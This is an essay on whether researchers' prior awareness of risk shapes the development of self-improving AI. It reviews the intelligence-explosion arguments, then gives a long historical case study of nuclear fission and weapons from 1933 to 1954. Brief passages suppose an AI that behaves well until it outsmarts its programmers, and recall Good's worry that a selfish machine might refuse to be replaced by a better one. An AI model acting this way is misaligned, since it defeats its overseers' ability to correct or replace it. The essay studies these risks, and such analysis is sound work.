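# How much risk awareness among researchers shapes the development of self-improving AI

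## The question and the main answers to it

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, training or tools to perform better. It may gain a little and then stop improving. For example, a program that rewrites its own search routine and runs ten per cent faster has improved itself, but the faster routine may be no better at finding the next improvement. Recursive self-improvement is the special case in which an AI system designs or improves its successor, which does the same in turn, and each step adds to the ability to take the next. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that recursive self-improvement could raise AI capability very fast and far beyond human level.

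If the hypothesis is right, a good deal depends on who first gets such a process to work and whether they understand what they have. Some writers think only researchers who already worried about catastrophe would understand it in time. Others think any competent researcher would, or that understanding it would not change what anyone did next, or that the process is not very dangerous.

### Good's argument and its proviso

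The hypothesis in its usual form comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

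The conclusion also requires that the series of improvements continue, because a machine that can design a better machine may start a series that ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. In the draft of a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) considered two values for k, the average number of further improvements that each self-improvement triggers: 0.9994 and 1.0006. While k stays below 1, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements, including itself, before the process stops. For 0.9994, that is about 1,700. At 1.0006 the total has no limit. The two values differ by only about 0.12 per cent, so researchers who add to a system slowly and steadily could push k above 1 without doing anything unusual. This calculation treats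 k as constant, but it may fall as the easy improvements run out, or rise as each gain makes the next one easier. Much of the technical dispute about the intelligence explosion is over which of these will happen.

Good had considered the dangers of an intelligence explosion before he wrote his proviso. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), an IBM lecture, held that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then a baby Newton for a little more money. This last machine would be educated, taught how it was made, and asked for a larger and more economical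 design. Good wanted the machines properly "motivated", and worried that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one. He also worried that several machines might come into conflict, so he thought there should eventually be only one, under the United Nations. His guess for the date was 1978. Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

Yet Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. The writer James Barrat complained in a Gizmodo piece that people who quote Good almost always leave out both this sentence and the proviso. Together, they show that Good, who named the intelligence explosion, saw the danger and still wanted the machine built early, though late in life he came to doubt the paper's opening claim.

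### Seeing, recognising, acting

Good's record is a reason to distinguish between a developer seeing that a technique works, seeing that it is dangerous, and acting on that danger. Recognition here means the second of these, when a developer understands that a technique could cause large-scale harm. It may come before the technique works, years afterward, or never.

Each of the main answers to the question is a claim about one of three probabilities: that the danger is real (d), that developers recognise it in time (r), and that they then do enough about it (a). The chance that recognition averts a catastrophe is d × r × a. To use invented numbers, if d is 0.5 and better awareness raises r from 0.5 to 0.9, that chance rises by 0.16 when a is 0.8, but by only 0.02 when a is 0.1. Those who think prior concern (worry about catastrophe that a researcher holds before the technique works) is necessary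 believe that r is low without it. Some critics think that r is high anyway, others that a is low whatever r is, and others that d is small. The probabilities are also not independent, since a researcher who has worried for years may both recognise the danger sooner and act more readily, while someone with a fortune at stake may be slow to do either.

People may fail to address a danger because nobody could have foreseen it with the knowledge of the time, or because somebody could have but nobody looked. They may also have had good evidence and denied it, or known of the danger and gone ahead because they thought the benefits justified the harm, which is easier when the harm falls on others. Risk awareness, meaning knowledge of the main arguments and evidence that a line of research could be dangerous, is an obvious remedy only when nobody looked. It cannot help with unforeseeable dangers,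 for which people can at best watch for early signs. Outsiders who can check the evidence are needed when people deny it, and someone with the power to change the terms on which the work proceeds is needed when people knowingly accept the danger.

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 gave engineers a term, "safety culture", for discussing cases in which people knew of a danger before an accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term in its report on the accident that year and defined it at length in 1991. It means the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety when safety competes with other goals. The group's first report put most of the blame on the operators, but its revised report of 1992 moved much of it to the reactor's design and the institutions behind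 the design. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had observed this effect in 1983, and the designers had written to the other plants about it. The fault was not fixed in time, apparently because people thought that those conditions would never arise. It is hard to say whether this was denial or acceptance of the risk, because the difference lies in what people privately believed.

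### Prior concern is needed

Yudkowsky begins his chapter by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He argues that few people would press a button that they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe. He worries about people who are confident that the button does something else.

He described two ways this could happen. In the first, researchers build AI by accumulating algorithms that work, without deeply understanding the whole system. They still believe it will be friendly, much as earlier researchers believed that their programs would be intelligent. On his account, the mistaken belief makes this fatal, because a team that knows it cannot build a friendly AI can hold off. In the second, the builders underrate intelligence. They picture something very good at chess and mathematics, and do not much care what it does because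 they do not think it is strong enough to hurt them.

Yudkowsky illustrated how tests may miss the mistake with a story that he admitted might be apocryphal. In it, army researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using half of their photographs and holding back the rest as a check. The network classified all the held-back photographs correctly but failed in the army's own trials. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the empty forest photographs on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognize the weather. An AI could likewise behave well while its programmers were smarter than it was, and go wrong once they no longer were. If so, the success of a technique will not prompt its makers to ask the question, and they will ask it only if they already had it in mind. This seems to me the core of the case for prior concern, and it applies even to intelligent,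 careful researchers.

Researchers who worry about risk in advance can still disagree about whether a given design is dangerous, though. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, was plainly thinking about the danger in 2001 when he proposed giving superintelligent machines an innate love of humans, by training them to recognise happiness in faces and voices and rewarding them for it. Yudkowsky, who was also worried, used the proposal as his example of technical failure, because a powerful enough machine might satisfy it by filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm.

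Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave another reason in 2025 why there might be little time to reconsider. He expects superintelligence to come not from large language models, the basis of today's leading systems, but from a much simpler kind of learning algorithm that somebody has yet to find. It would be closer to that of the human cortex, which he takes as proof that such an algorithm exists. He guesses that once a system of this kind does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take zero to thirty more person-years of work and zero to two calendar years. It might need no more hardware than one gaming graphics card. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the sharp rise further, but the rise would not depend on it.

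In this view, the people who matter are small groups outside the large companies who test toy models and publish the results openly. Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone he knows of in the most dangerous line of work already describes it as safety research on "controllability" or "robustness", and that these people are generally sincere but mistaken. Once the method was public, tens of thousands of actors could use it, so relying on each of them to recognise the danger is a weak defence. If twenty groups each have an independent 95 per cent chance of recognising the danger, the probability that all of them do is about 36 per cent, and with a thousand groups it is practically zero.

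Byrnes's case depends mostly on his reading of neuroscience, and he offers the figures as guesses. The hardware estimate is easy to challenge, because the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and at one byte each they would fill 100 terabytes, far more than a gaming card holds. But the argument about recognition holds even if the numbers are off by a good deal. If the interval were five years instead of two, a group that had never thought about the danger would still have to learn of it, believe it and change course while its results were getting better every month.

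### Competence is enough

Carl Shulman, who has also written on the risks of AI, replied to this kind of pessimism that Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and others came to the same worries independently. They did so by understanding computers and thinking a few steps ahead, without a movement to tell them.

*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex blog post, argued against the idea that only outsiders worry, saying that leaders of the field had helped to raise the issue from the very beginning. In a 1951 passage quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing warned that a thinking machine might think better than its makers. He added that even if people could keep it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas includes John von Neumann's remark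 that the building of automata by automata could "become explosive", with each producing others more complex than itself.

These people were closer to participants in one long conversation than to independent discoverers. Good had worked with Turing, and his 1962 essay opens with Turing's article on thinking machines and cites Minsky's survey of the field. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good's paragraph. Minsky discussed AI risk in a 1983 afterword to a novel by Vinge, according to a post by Luke Muehlhauser that the Longterm Wiki copies. These connections weaken Shulman's point but don't defeat it, because the people involved knew the machines and were having this conversation decades before anyone set up an institute devoted to the risk.

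A bigger difficulty is that the list records only the people who spoke up, and gives little indication of how many equally able colleagues never considered the matter. Good found it curious that his point came up so seldom outside science fiction. Four decades later Yudkowsky, who knew Good's paper, could find no major work on AI as a global catastrophic risk to cite. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger recall that as late as 2013 their side was arguing with people who thought that human-level AI was impossible, couldn't exceed humans by much, or would be good by nature. They are partisans, since both worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and a commenter disputed part of their history, saying that the institute had itself meant to build a self-improving "seed AI". That correction is also a problem for Shulman, because Yudkowsky set out to build such a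 machine before he came to fear it.

Evidence about Turing and Good applies only in part to a team whose own program has just begun to work. The two men were speculating about machines that did not exist, and they had nothing to lose by considering an alarming possibility.

### Incentives decide

Risk awareness may matter little, because people who recognise a danger go ahead anyway. A developer who holds back gives up money, standing and influence over what comes next, and the world is no safer if a rival then builds the same thing. Someone who believes this has a reason to continue despite knowing the danger. A conscientious developer may have an extra reason to hurry if she thinks she would be more careful than her closest rival. Game theory models of such races make this reasoning precise.

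Vinge took this view of governments as well as firms. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings too great an advantage to forgo. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and colleagues likewise thought that competitive advantage would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. So the writers who did most to spread awareness of the danger did not think awareness would be enough.

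Yudkowsky's chapter sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy, such as speeding up a desirable technology, needs one capable group. A majoritarian strategy, such as slowing a dangerous technology, needs most of the field or most governments. A unanimous strategy, which stopping a technology altogether tends to require, fails if a single actor defects. Making one group aware of a risk is easy, but making everyone aware is nearly impossible, so the value of awareness depends heavily on which kind of strategy the danger calls for.

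Incentives can change, however, because customers, insurers, courts and colleagues set them in response to what they know. A researcher who alone recognises a danger may be powerless. But if her whole profession recognises it, and its members know that the others do too, that shared belief can change what researchers are rewarded for, a result sometimes called safety culture. The claim that incentives decide how AI develops is therefore strongest over months, when incentives are fixed, and weaker over decades.

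### The danger is doubtful

If self-improving AI poses little danger, developers lose little by never thinking about the risk, and people who warn them waste time and may do harm. François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in 2017 that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. In his view, a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture, so a better brain in the same circumstances does not automatically achieve more. He also argued that science already improves itself recursively by making tools that make better science, yet exponentially growing effort has produced roughly linear progress because new bottlenecks appear as fast as people remove old ones. On this view, k in the chain reaction gradually falls as the system improves.

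Objections of this type are old. An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay commented in a note to it that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, tried to make the limit rigorous. For a method to count as explosive, he required each improved program to quickly solve every problem of a given size in a class for which nobody knows a fast general solution. Muehlhauser replied that this asks too much, since a program need only improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. His reply seems right on this point, because a proof that no machine can be perfect at everything doesn't show that machines must stop just above human level.

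Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects arrive over decades because organisations and laws change slowly however fast the methods improve. They think danger comes more from a system's power than from its intelligence, and that people decide how much power it gets. They expect a system that takes its instructions disastrously literally to show the fault in small jobs long before anyone trusts it with large ones. This conflicts with the story of the tanks, because Yudkowsky expects the worst faults to appear only when circumstances change. Much of the disagreement about awareness depends on whether ordinary testing works. If it does, a developer who never thinks about catastrophe will find the problem anyway.

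Some researchers who doubt the danger know the arguments for it thoroughly. Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build general AI, reported having at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". He did not deny that there were risks, but he rejected the claim that an advanced AI without provable safeguards would probably end in disaster. A survey would therefore be wrong to count him as unaware of the risks, and a campaign would be wrong to expect more of the same arguments to persuade him.

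None of these writers shows that the probability of catastrophe is zero, and a small d multiplied by a very large loss may still justify some attention. But if they are right, that attention deserves no special priority over other uses of a researcher's time.

### There may be no moment to recognise

All four answers assume that a technique starts to work and that its developer either does or does not understand it. Progress may instead be too gradual to single out one such technique. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has proposed a concrete test for gradual progress, which is whether world output doubles over a full four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. In that case, many teams would each contribute a few per cent, the world would already look strange before AI passed human level, and no one could name the day recursive self-improvement began. Some researchers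 have described a similar picture in interviews.

Gradual progress helps researchers recognize risk because each stage gives some warning of the next, and mistakes can be small before they are large. But it also makes risk harder to recognize, because each step looks like the one before. A team that would stop at a sudden jump in capability may have no rule for stopping during a gradual rise. Byrnes argues that smooth progress requires something that holds AI back for years while still letting the systems be impressive, and he cannot see what that would be in the kind of AI he expects. Soares and Bensinger concede that people might fumble their way to an AI with drastic powers before it has improved itself much, in which case a laboratory that relied on self-improvement as its warning sign would get no warning.

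### What to look for in the cases

These answers can be tested to some extent against the history of past technologies and the short history of AI, because each implies something different about who saw a danger, when they saw it, and what they did.

| If this is right | Who should have seen the danger, and when | What should have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prior concern is needed | People who were worried beforehand; able builders without that worry should have missed it or taken years | Conduct should differ between worried and unworried builders of the same thing |
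| Competence is enough | The builders themselves, soon after success, in several places at once | Earlier opinions should make little difference |
| Incentives decide | Often the builders, early and in private | Work should go on until a law, a price or a rival's position changes |
| The danger is doubtful | Alarm should have come early and proved exaggerated | Those who ignored it should have lost little, and ordinary fixes should have sufficed |
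| Progress is gradual | Nobody on a date that a historian could name | Changes should be piecemeal and follow visible harm |

Some of these expectations overlap. A long delay before anyone spoke is equally consistent with a lack of concern, private knowledge and a commercial motive, and only letters, memoranda or testimony can distinguish them. A warning of harm that never occurred may have been wrong, or it may have led people to take precautions that prevented the harm. The record also overrepresents techniques that did great harm, because they leave inquiries and archives behind, while a researcher who saw where an idea was leading and quietly dropped it may have left nothing.

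## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1954

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into two lighter ones. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, uncharged particles from the nucleus that can split more nuclei. When this process sustains itself, it is called a chain reaction. It runs slowly in a reactor and extremely fast in a bomb.

Writers on technological risk often cite Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, as someone who saw a danger years ahead and acted on it. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone identified fission. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to check this account. She concluded that Szilard made several important predictions that came true and kept many sensitive results out of print. She also concluded that he probably slowed the German bomb project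 somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes her conclusions as not separately vetted.

### An idea with a missing part

In 1932 Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a 1913 novel by H. G. Wells in which scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933 and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a 1956 war. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that the book made a great impression on him but that he took it for fiction. In September 1933 he read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed industrial-scale atomic energy as moonshine. Rutherford meant with the means and knowledge of the day, and Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* lists Niels Bohr, Albert Einstein and Isidor Rabi among the physicists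 who agreed with him. Szilard was still thinking about the speech when he crossed a London street and realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

Szilard didn't know of any element that could sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked suitable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He applied for a patent anyway, in March 1934, and assigned it to the British Admiralty, because an inventor could keep a patent secret only by giving it to the government. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that he warned the government of a small but real chance of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of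 physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. He expected most people to think this premature until it was too late.

British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's idea, and they had good reasons. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy points out that the patent relied on a process nobody had observed, and that Szilard mixed his good idea with many wrong ones. He thinks people who considered Szilard a bit of a crank in 1934 may have been right on the evidence they had. He also sees the patent mainly as a bid for official attention and money, though Szilard remembered it somewhat differently. If that was the aim, it failed. Szilard asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test all 92 known elements, but Weizmann could not raise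 it. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad he had not started the search in Britain, because it might have given Germany the bomb first.

By the end of 1938 Leo Szilard had given up on the nuclear chain reaction, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent on it. In Berlin that same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, which was evidence of the fission his chain reaction needed.

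### Four years of fission that nobody noticed

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. That year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and got a mixture of radioactive substances, which they took to include new elements heavier than uranium. Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover the element rhenium, did not accept this. She wrote that conceivably "the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (quoted in Physics Today's *Ida Noddack*, 2016). She did no experiment to support the suggestion. Other scientists generally ignored her paper (Physics Today, *Explaining a few discoveries*).

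Pearson's *On the belated discovery of fission* (2015) calls the discovery totally unexpected. Theory had given physicists no reason to look for fission, and they assumed that a neutron could only chip a particle or two off a nucleus. Sime's *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* (2015) adds that chemists wrongly expected elements beyond uranium to behave like the transition metals, so for four years Hahn, one of the best radiochemists in the world, misidentified fragments of uranium as new heavy elements. In a reply under the same title, Pearson doubts that better chemistry would have made Fermi listen to Noddack. Fermi had also not followed up the warning that the uranium samples showed too many different half-lives for any simple process.

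In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann found barium in their irradiated uranium. A barium nucleus has little more than half the mass of a uranium nucleus, so the uranium could not have just lost small fragments. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, his longtime collaborator, who had fled Germany that summer. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus could stretch and divide like a drop of liquid, and that each division would release about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts for a chemical reaction.

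Frisch recalled that even then a colleague in Copenhagen, Christian Møller, had to suggest the idea of a chain reaction to him, and that he first objected that deposits of uranium ore would have blown up long ago. Frisch had helped explain fission but needed someone else to point out its most important consequence, which seems like good evidence that people can understand a discovery without recognizing its dangers. But the delay was short, and in early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare isotope that splits most easily. The figure was much too low, but it persuaded British officials to take the bomb seriously.

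### What counts as a remote possibility

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, and immediately saw that it might release neutrons that could split more uranium. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the fragments of a uranium nucleus have too many. A uranium-235 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron contains 236 protons and neutrons. If it splits into barium and krypton, the heaviest stable forms of those elements contain 138 and 86, or 224 in total, which leaves twelve extra neutrons. Some of these would turn into protons inside the fragments, but others might escape.

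For five years Szilard had been looking for a reaction that absorbed one neutron and released more than one, and thinking about what somebody might do with it. Wellerstein told Grace that this left Szilard better prepared than anyone else when news of fission came. It also let him see quickly which of his old ideas were wrong.

Fermi had left Fascist Italy for Columbia University in New York, and he thought of the chain reaction independently within weeks. By one account that Weart cites, he made a rough calculation of the hole that a kilogram of uranium could make in Manhattan. But he thought it unlikely that fission would release enough neutrons. Szilard asked Rabi, who also worked at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when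 Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

The three could agree on the number and still disagree about what to do. At a probability of ten per cent, a precaution that is sure to work is worth taking if the loss it prevents is more than ten times the loss it causes. Here the precaution meant some delay and perhaps lost credit for a discovery, and it might keep an atomic bomb out of Hitler's hands. Szilard described the disagreement as one about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it conservative to play down a possibility until somebody had shown it to be real, which is a good rule for a scientist deciding what to claim. Szilard thought it conservative to assume that the chain reaction would work and prepare for it.

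This is fairly strong evidence that prior concern matters, because the two men were equally aware of the idea and later worked together in the same building. Fermi saw the possibility through competence about as soon as Szilard did through worry, but he did not treat it as a reason to change his behaviour. He was still open with the authorities about it, and discussed it with the US Navy in March 1939, though the meeting led to nothing. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official account that the US government released in 1945, reports that he told the Navy uranium might yield either a controlled reaction or an explosive one, but warned that the data might be too thin for accurate predictions.

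### The secrecy dispute of 1939

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group was the other one likely to look for neutrons from fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy.

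Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons from fission after an afternoon's work. Fermi's group found them too. Both groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay publication. But Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had just published in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. They had received no cable from Szilard and assumed he had given up on withholding results.

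The number of neutrons each fission releases was still unpublished. For a chain reaction, an average of at least one of these neutrons must cause another fission, and the rest can escape or be absorbed by other nuclei. The Columbia groups estimated about two neutrons per fission, so half had to cause another fission, and a chain reaction looked barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5, so 40 per cent is enough. A physicist who believed it was 3.5 would think less than 30 per cent was enough and would find a chain reaction much easier to imagine.

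On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. According to Weart, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain, Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back future papers. Joliot's was the only major laboratory that had not yet agreed.

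Joliot's team discussed the proposal at length and had several reasons to refuse. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he did not believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two Central European refugees were promoting. If others published first, his group might lose the credit and the money for the nuclear power research they wanted to do. The bomb also seemed far off to them, because people then thought it would need tons of ordinary uranium. A press release from the American agency Science Service had also led the French to believe, wrongly, that the Carnegie group had already announced their result. Joliot cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and soon afterwards that he would publish.

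On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. It was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. None of them needed a movement or a novel to see that the number was dangerous, or at least useful in a war. This supports the view that competence is enough to recognize a risk once the evidence is public. Unfortunately, this recognition also led them to start weapons research.

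Weart thinks that the secrecy campaign nearly succeeded. That may be too generous, because German physicists already knew about fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves, as Bohr, Fermi and Joliot all pointed out. Secrecy might have gained some months. The scheme was also what Yudkowsky calls a unanimous strategy, one that needs everyone to cooperate, so Joliot's refusal was enough to defeat it. At Columbia, George Pegram, the head of the physics department, made the final decision, partly on the basis of a misunderstanding. Szilard recalled that Rabi thought the results had already leaked to the University of Illinois, but the physicist there who knew of them had heard from Szilard himself and had promised to keep quiet.

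### Graphite and the German project

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. In *Neutron production and absorption in uranium*, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939) tested about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide in a tank of water. At first they concluded that such a system would sustain a chain reaction, but a visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them that the water would absorb too many neutrons. Szilard then turned to graphite. In February 1940 he wrote a paper on a graphite reactor and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it.

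That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. It absorbed very few, so graphite would work. Szilard suggested keeping the value secret and Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi complied. Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

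It might have led the Germans to check their result, and perhaps to suspect impurities in their graphite. Boron, a common impurity, absorbs neutrons strongly, and according to the Nuclear Museum, the Americans had to work with their suppliers to deal with it. But a graphite reactor alone would not have given Germany a bomb. The German army decided in 1942 that the work was unlikely to affect the war and gave up control of it, while the United States went on to spend about $2 billion. So secrecy is more likely to have removed one possible route to a German bomb than to have prevented a bomb.

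Two other papers from 1940 show how much the decision to publish depended on whether researchers connected their work with fission. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton wrote that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not connected their work on new elements with fission. They were excellent scientists, but nothing in their experiment prompted them to consider the connection. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee to screen fission papers for American journals. Within weeks, the committee controlled what the journals printed about fission, with no government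 participation.

Supporters of secrecy did not foresee that the absence of papers could itself alert other countries. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

### How k decides between dying out and growth

In Yudkowsky's comparison, k for a reactor or a bomb is the multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, rather than the number of further improvements each improvement causes. If one generation contains N fissions, the next contains N × k, and after n generations there are N × kⁿ. If a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions, after 10,000 generations there are about 2.5 per generation if k is 0.9994 and about 400,000 if k is 1.0006. In a bomb, k may be close to 2, so the number of fissions roughly doubles each generation.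 Going from one fission to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 takes about 81 doublings. Each takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 81 take less than a millionth of a second.

The value of k depends on the pile's materials and size. Neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger pile has less surface for its volume, so k rises as the pile grows. Fermi could calculate the size at which k would reach 1. The physicist Arthur Compton recalled that when he came to recruit Fermi for the reactor project, Fermi went to the blackboard and derived the critical size of a chain-reacting sphere, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *The "Last Universal Scientist" Takes Charge*.

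Fermi's team built the first reactor in a court under the stands of a Chicago sports ground by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. They could also measure how close the reactor was to the threshold. Below it, each stray neutron starts a chain that eventually ends. The average chain has 1/(1 − k) members, the same formula as for self-improvements, which gives 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The inverse of the neutron count therefore falls towards zero as k approaches 1. Fermi plotted a quantity of this kind after each layer and could see in advance that the fifty-seventh would be enough to reach the threshold. The team stopped adding layers at that point, with the control rods in place. On 2 December 1942 they pulled the last rod out step by step, and k reached about 1.0006.

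At that value the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. Most neutrons in such a pile complete a generation in around a thousandth of a second, so if all of them had done so, the reaction would have doubled in about one second. It took about two minutes, because roughly 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from fission come out seconds later, from the decay of the fragments. Without these delayed neutrons k would have been about 0.994, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived, which gave the operators time to push a rod back in. The Carnegie group had found them in early 1939, and Szilard had rightly called them harmless. If k had risen by much more than half a per cent above 1, the reaction would no longer have depended on the delayed neutrons and could have doubled in a fraction of a second.

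So the builders knew of a threshold, had an instrument that showed them approaching it, and knew of a second threshold they had to stay below. Yudkowsky took his figure of 1.0006 for the intelligence explosion from this reactor, but there is no agreed way to measure k for a self-improving AI. Fermi was extremely careful at Chicago, once he had a theory of the danger and a number to watch, which suggests that his attitude in 1939 was not carelessness.

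### The atmosphere and Castle Bravo

In the summer of 1942 a group of theorists under Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat would ignite more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe checked the idea and soon found it extremely unlikely. The question again depended on a threshold, because the burning can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it, and the gas radiates energy away very fast.

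Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first test. Where they did not know how fast nitrogen would react, they made assumptions that favoured ignition, and they still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Compton had told her the project would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such chance. The response to a possible catastrophe was quick and competent, but the people who judged the risk acceptable were also building the bomb, and nobody outside the project could check their work.

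Twelve years later, a similar group of weapon designers got a less extreme question badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses with the deuterium. About 60 per cent of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers had treated as practically inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron. The bomb therefore produced much more tritium than planned, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

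Fallout reached inhabited islands in the Marshalls, and the Americans did not evacuate the people of Rongelap until two days later. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and made all 23 of its crew ill. The radio operator died that September.

The two calculations differed in how they allowed for ignorance. The researchers who studied atmospheric ignition checked whether any plausible reaction rate could lead to disaster. Bravo's designers made a best estimate from a list of reactions that was missing one. They knew they were handling something dangerous, but that did not help them find the missing reaction.

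### What awareness changed

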